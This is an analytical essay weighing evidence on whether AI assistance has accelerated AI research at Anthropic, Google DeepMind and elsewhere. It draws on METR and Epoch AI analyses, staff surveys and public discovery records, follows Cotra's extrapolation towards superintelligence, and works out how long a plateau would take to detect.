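METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, but other inputs are harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects the computing power used for experiments, which METR did not rule out. In the model he uses, doubling that computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI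 helps no more than before.

He adds that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. AI assistance and computing power for experiments would then rise together, and no one could separate their effects by looking at a graph of progress. Part of the gain from the extra computers might also be an indirect effect of AI, since without AI the company might not have diverted so many to research.

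Measures of individual productivity don't settle whether AI research has sped up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must still have more than doubled researchers' output, if each line of code is as good as before and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

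Other survey questions yield much smaller estimates. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use leading models instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this trade implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast with the leading models. That figure excludes any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, so it probably underestimates AI's total effect.

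### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Google published its findings in October 2026 in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers its latest model. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

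Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that a laboratory must double its research effort every year to keep progressing at the same rate. If its staff supply 1.4 times as much effort as the year before, and AI makes that effort 1.43 times as productive, the total doubles. AI then accounts for about half of the growth in effort, but the capability index still rises in a straight line, whereas without AI progress would slow.

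Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to later models than the October report covered. According to Tadepalli, two other Google models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, were doing extremely well on benchmarks by November 22. Faster releases also do not necessarily mean faster improvement, since a company that releases twice as many models can make half as much progress with each.

The difference between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain. The companies used different indices, and whether the same models seem to accelerate can depend on the choice of tests. Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 also lowered the rate METR used for comparison, whereas Google's index had been rising steadily. If the true figure for Anthropic is near the bottom of METR's range, these differences could explain most of the gap.

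If the true figure is nearer 2, Anthropic has probably gained more from AI than Google has, which would fit the lower estimate for all developers together. But Tadepalli points out that Google has been catching up on public benchmarks. If help from AI now largely determined who makes progress, a laboratory that gets less of it should be falling behind. He acknowledges that Google may still be behind on unreleased models, so this is only moderate evidence that AI assistance isn't yet decisive.

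### An earlier acceleration with a different cause

AI progress also sped up before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress against eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of each record and checked how well the curve predicted the following months. It then added a little more data and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve just because it fits past data closely.

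Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for other models, predicted these measures best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the data don't show whether the pace was still increasing.

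The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code for a machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, so a new way of training and using models can speed up progress without AI doing the research. They also complicate METR's comparison, because they appeared during its baseline period. The baseline rate already included some of their gains, and Anthropic's later pace was faster still. The 1.9 figure isn't enough to tell whether that further increase came from automated research or from getting more out of the same kind of training.

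The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easier. If a developer trains its models more on such tasks, its index can rise faster than the models improve at other work. Google's index could be distorted in the same way if its tests resemble the training tasks. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for a similar reason.

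Some of the faster pace may also be temporary. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and still have 90% left for everything else. Once reinforcement learning takes up half, it can at most double unless the developer's total computing power grows. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's data, therefore predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year towards the earlier rate of about threefold. The trend that METR reported in November was still close to tenfold a year.

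### Discoveries that anyone can count

Tests measure what a model can do when asked. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* instead collected public records of new discoveries, whether or not AI had helped make them.

| Record | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by August 4 |
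| New combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Ben Green's list of 100 mathematics problems | Just under 2 solved a year | 3 solved or partly solved |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year | No sign of acceleration |

People began finding software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, much faster. AI found at least 18 of the 39 discovered in OpenSSL. But people also spent much more looking for flaws, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model usage to find and fix them. Many of the new finds may matter little in practice. Across all software, reports of vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. That gap may narrow, because attackers can start exploiting a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

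In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. The number of papers can double without the number of discoveries doubling, and the lists of famous problems are so short that two or three solutions can change the rate at which they are solved.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of optimisation, including Stockfish, data compression and the NanoGPT speedrun. This surprised METR because AI agents had already improved several individual programs. One possible explanation is that companies have little reason to publish cheaper ways to train models, so the most valuable discoveries may raise Anthropic's index without appearing in any public record.

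Part of the survey was out of date within two months. One of its seven records was the exponent for multiplying large matrices, which six improvements since 2010 had lowered by a total of 0.0024. OpenAI's October proof lowered it from 2.3713 to 2.25, about fifty times as much as those six improvements combined. Nothing in the steady record before October had suggested such a large drop. That proof and the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis make the evidence for acceleration in mathematics and the theory of algorithms much stronger than it was in August.

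### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks what follows if METR's conclusions are right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training. If each contributed half of past progress and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

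Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

pace of software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays on its old trend, research labour must rise by the square of the increase in pace, so progress two to three times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Labour here means the work people do with AI's help. A tenfold increase is equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, which is worth far more than hiring ten times as many people.

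The result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but I give the match little weight because the polls were very informal and the formula is only a rough guess. The calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments stayed on trend. If it had doubled relative to trend, the formula would require only half as much labour.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds as AI improves, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

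A simple calculation shows how much depends on compounding. Suppose Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress, measured at its old pace, in one year. The next 12 months depend on how the pace changes with each further two years' worth:

| Change in pace | Successive speeds, relative to the old pace | Progress in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 2, 2, 2 | 2 years' worth |
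| Rises by the same amount each time | 3, 4, 5 | 3.3 years' worth |
| Doubles each time | 4, 8, 16 | No limit |

The last row ignores the time each round of research takes, as does the growth equation with r above 1. All three rows start from the same doubled pace, so we can't use METR's estimate to predict which one to expect. The answer depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much experiments slow research.

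Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are evidence for compounding, though not overwhelming evidence. He says they suggest that more capable models add more research labour than he had expected, and that they count against the view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster. But he still finds it plausible that computing power will cap the acceleration at several times today's pace.

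Lifland and colleagues are more confident. They had expected less acceleration by now, and they now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. One of their simpler forecasts gives the same year without assuming further acceleration. Tadepalli replies that even AI that can automate AI research may need data from outside the laboratory to match experts at everything else. METR's findings at Anthropic provide no direct evidence about that further step.

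### How long it would take to notice a plateau

A plateau in Anthropic's index would be a run of new models that scored about the same as the last one, even though the company kept adding researchers, computers and AI assistance. A slowdown from twice the 2024 and 2025 rate back to that rate would not be a plateau, because the models would still be improving as fast as they did in those years.

A plateau would not show up on some graphs. Epoch AI's usual method includes only models that beat every earlier one, so during a plateau the graph would gain no new points and the fitted trend would stay as steep as before. Epoch AI also uses a version that carries the best score forward each day, and that line would go flat.

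How soon a change stands out depends on its size and on how much scores vary by chance. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, a new model arrives every two months, and each score is typically 2 points above or below the trend. An analyst fits a line to the new models alone and looks for a change larger than twice the line's standard error:

| Change | New models needed | Time from the first to the last of them |
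|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 4 | 6 months |
| Progress halves | 6 | 10 months |
| Progress slows by a fifth | 10 | 18 months |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and that the tests stay equally informative. METR had about a year of data on Anthropic's faster pace, and estimates from different analyses still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

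People outside the companies would notice a stall even later than people inside. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A stall could take months to become public, as an acceleration can, particularly if the company is still releasing models it finished earlier.

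The public records would be even harder to interpret. Reports of software flaws could fall because AI had stopped improving or because it had already found most of the flaws. Progress can also resume after a long flat stretch. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made little progress from January to August 2025, then began setting records regularly again in September. Six months without improvement in one company's index would therefore be a reason to look for a cause. But establishing a plateau across the field would probably take a year or more, with several developers stalling on tests that still had room for higher scores.
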